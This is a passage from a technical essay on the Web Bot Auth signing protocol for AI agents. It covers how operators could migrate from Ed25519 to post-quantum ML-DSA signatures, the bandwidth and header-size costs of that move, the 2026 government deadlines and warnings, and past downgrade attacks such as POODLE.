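The protocol does less well at exercising its options for change. It has no version number, so sites can tell the old form of one header from the new form only because the old one begins with a quotation mark. The next change may not be as easy to detect.

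Web Bot Auth allows for future additions to the methods sites use to find keys and to the signature algorithms. Sites must ignore a method they don't support, but the draft reserves no dummy values to test whether they do. The IETF could reserve a few, and agent operators could then include a meaningless method in some requests or a key with a meaningless algorithm in their directories. If a site rejected a whole directory because of one unfamiliar key, the site's operator would find out while the fault was still easy to fix.

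Keys can carry an end date, and the key in the draft's sample directory lasts 30 days, but the old header form has no end date. The working group could set one, or tell sites to drop the form once it accounts for less than, say, 1% of signed requests. Either would be easier now than after the draft becomes a standard.

A threshold like that requires measurement, and outsiders can measure only part of the system. Key directories are public and have a standard location, so a researcher could count them and record which algorithms they use. Only the sites and content delivery networks that receive signed requests can count them, and none regularly publishes a figure comparable to Google's chart of IPv6 use.

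### Replacing the signature algorithm

The most likely test of these rules is a change of algorithm. The draft's sample directory uses Ed25519, a fast signature scheme based on elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could forge signatures made with elliptic curves or RSA. In 2024 NIST published ML-DSA, a post-quantum scheme, meaning one designed to resist quantum as well as ordinary computers. Its signatures are much larger:

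| Algorithm | Signature (bytes) | Signature as sent in the header (bytes) | Public key (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 64 | 88 | 32 |
| ECDSA with the P-384 curve | 96 | 128 | 96 |
| RSA with a 3,072-bit key | 384 | 512 | about 387 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 | 3,228 | 1,312 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 | 4,412 | 1,952 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 | 6,172 | 2,592 |

The header column is larger because web headers carry text, and the usual encoding turns every three bytes into four characters.

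In the flight example, the agent operator could move from Ed25519 to ML-DSA-44 like this:

1. The IETF adds ML-DSA to its register of signature algorithms for web messages, since key directories may list only registered algorithms. The working group also defines how to compute the fingerprint of an ML-DSA key, which the draft does only for the older types.
2. The airline's delivery network updates the software that checks signatures. The airline itself has nothing to do.
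3. The operator publishes an ML-DSA key at agent.example, next to its Ed25519 key.
4. The agent signs each request twice, under the labels sig1 and sig2. A site that doesn't support ML-DSA checks the Ed25519 signature.
5. The operator sends a small share of requests with only the ML-DSA signature, to find out which sites treat them worse. It then sets an end date for the old key.
6. The operator removes the old key, and sites stop accepting it once they refresh their stored copies of the directory.

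Step 4 resembles dual stack, because the operator has to support both algorithms but gets no protection until step 6. Until then, someone who can forge Ed25519 signatures will send a request with only a forged Ed25519 signature. Valsorda (2026) makes the same point about authentication in general in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. It is secure only once nothing vulnerable is still trusted.

Unlike a network that adopts IPv6, an operator can complete the switch to ML-DSA on its own. Once it removes its old key, sites with an up-to-date copy of the directory will reject any forged Ed25519 signature in its name, even if every other operator still uses Ed25519. However, sites that don't support ML-DSA can no longer verify its agents. If those sites receive 10% of its requests, its agents lose any advantage that signing gave them on that 10%.

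The operator depends on others only for the security of HTTPS, which sites use to fetch the key directory. An attacker who could forge the certificate for agent.example and intercept the connection could supply false keys. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) explains that certificates take so long to replace because the certificate authorities, the servers and the software that trusts those authorities all have to change. A browser that accepts a new authority remains exposed until it stops accepting the old one.

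### What larger signatures cost

An ML-DSA-44 signature adds 3,140 more bytes to a request than an Ed25519 signature does. That would come to about 183 gigabytes for the 58.2 million requests that DataDome counted from agentic browsers in September 2026, and about 39 terabytes for the 12.4 billion it counted from two Meta crawlers in a quarter. These amounts are small compared with the pages the agents download, and they would be spread across many sites.

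Header size limits could cause more trouble than the total traffic. Apache, a common web server, rejects header lines longer than about 8 kilobytes by default. If an agent and the company running its browser both sign with ML-DSA-65, the two signatures take up 8,824 bytes, too many for one line. Two ML-DSA-44 signatures would fit, at 6,456 bytes. Engineers would have to test this on real sites, since firewalls and delivery networks set their own limits.

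Larger signatures also give agents a stronger incentive to reuse them. When an agent sends several requests over one connection, web compression can replace a repeated header with a short reference, so an agent that reuses a signature sends it in full only once. Each reuse saves about 37 times as many bytes with ML-DSA-44 as with Ed25519. But reuse makes replay attacks easier, so Meunier and Major advise against it. They mention an alternative in which the site checks one signature and then issues a temporary session credential, but someone could steal that too.

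Signatures on audit records need to stay secure for longer than signatures on web requests. Forging a request for a fare search is useless once the request has expired, but a dispute over a signed payment mandate may arise years after the purchase. If Ed25519 has been broken by then, the user could claim that the mandate was forged, and a dishonest company could create a backdated one. Recording the mandate in a transparency log at the time of purchase would help, as long as the log's signatures were still secure. Designers of delegation and audit protocols therefore have good reason to use post-quantum signatures from the start, especially as they have few existing users to convert.

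### Deadlines and the December 2026 warnings

The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, an executive order of 22 June 2026, requires the US government's most important civilian systems to use post-quantum methods to agree on encryption keys by the end of 2030, and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. Two days later, the Office of Management and Budget's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) gave agencies instructions for carrying out the order. Officials also have until 19 December to propose a rule that would require certain contractors to comply by the end of 2030. That rule might apply to some large agent operators that sell to the government, but it wouldn't necessarily cover the signatures their agents send to shops.

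New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Google aims to finish its own switch to such algorithms in 2029. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations with critical systems or valuable data to complete the most important parts of their switch by 1 January 2031.

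Federal agencies' record on IPv6 is a reason to doubt that they will all be on time. Hurst points to DNSSEC as another example. Agencies were supposed to sign their domain names with it by December 2009, but NIST still finds unsigned federal domains almost 17 years later.

The schedule may turn out to be too slow anyway. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up, citing discoveries by AI companies. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the affected algorithms. They described no immediate threat to the public and reported that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected, but they moved up the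 migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Commentators disagree about whether Ed25519 is among the weakened algorithms. The NSA told operators to look for algorithms outside its approved lists, and its examples included Ed25519's family. Valsorda infers that elliptic curves of this size, including P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred larger curves and RSA keys. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the NSA usually approves only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving out Ed25519 doesn't imply it is insecure.

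Chrome's decision the next day to phase out certificate authorities that use P-256 by March 2027 makes Valsorda's reading more plausible, at least for that curve, because such a short deadline would be odd if the aim were only to tidy up a list. An operator could publish a new P-384 or RSA key this week without waiting to find out whether that reading is right. Web signatures already support both types, and Valsorda considers them acceptable stopgaps where ML-DSA isn't available.

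The stopgaps may not last. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Cloudflare's head, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed on the findings and advised people to assume that they affect anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Even ML-DSA may need a successor. Anthropic published separate work that week on the mathematics behind it, and Otto reports that the company sees no practical attack but is "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. An operator that moves to ML-DSA in 2027 may have to repeat the same six steps later, so it should keep the old procedure and test it regularly.

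### The case against flexibility

Attackers can exploit every option that makes a protocol easier to replace. Thaler warns that an attacker can force the other side to use the weaker of two protocols by pretending not to understand the stronger one.

This happened to TLS in 2014, partly because of ossification. Some faulty servers rejected new versions of the protocol, so browsers retried failed connections with an older one. In an attack called POODLE, someone on the same network made connections fail until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0, an obsolete version from 1996 with a known type of weakness. The attacker could then recover login cookies.

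Supporting several algorithms can also be dangerous. In 2015, security researcher Tim McLean showed that several software libraries let the sender of a login token choose how the receiver checked it. An attacker could name "none" as the algorithm, and the library would accept the token without a signature.

Some engineers therefore prefer to remove choices. WireGuard, a protocol for private networks, has a single set of algorithms and no negotiation, so an attacker can't trick it into using a weaker set. TLS 1.3 keeps negotiation but cuts the list of encryption options to five. Thaler also notes that developers often neglect a protocol's extension points to save time or money, and that moving to a new protocol can be easier than getting everyone to implement them properly.

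A fixed algorithm would be risky for agents, because if it failed, every operator and site would have to update at once. Web Bot Auth allows a limited choice of algorithms, which the operator makes by deciding which keys to publish, without any negotiation between agent and site. A forger can use only an algorithm for which the operator still has a key in its directory. Meunier and Major also forbid signatures based on shared secrets. To avoid the mistake with login tokens, a site should take the algorithm from the published key and ignore any different one named in the request.

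The remaining danger is that an operator publishes a new key and never removes the old one. Sites could reduce it by refusing signatures made with the old key once the operator's stronger key has been available for, say, 90 days. This would lock out honest agents still running old software, so delivery networks would have to announce the rule well in advance and measure how many requests it would affect.
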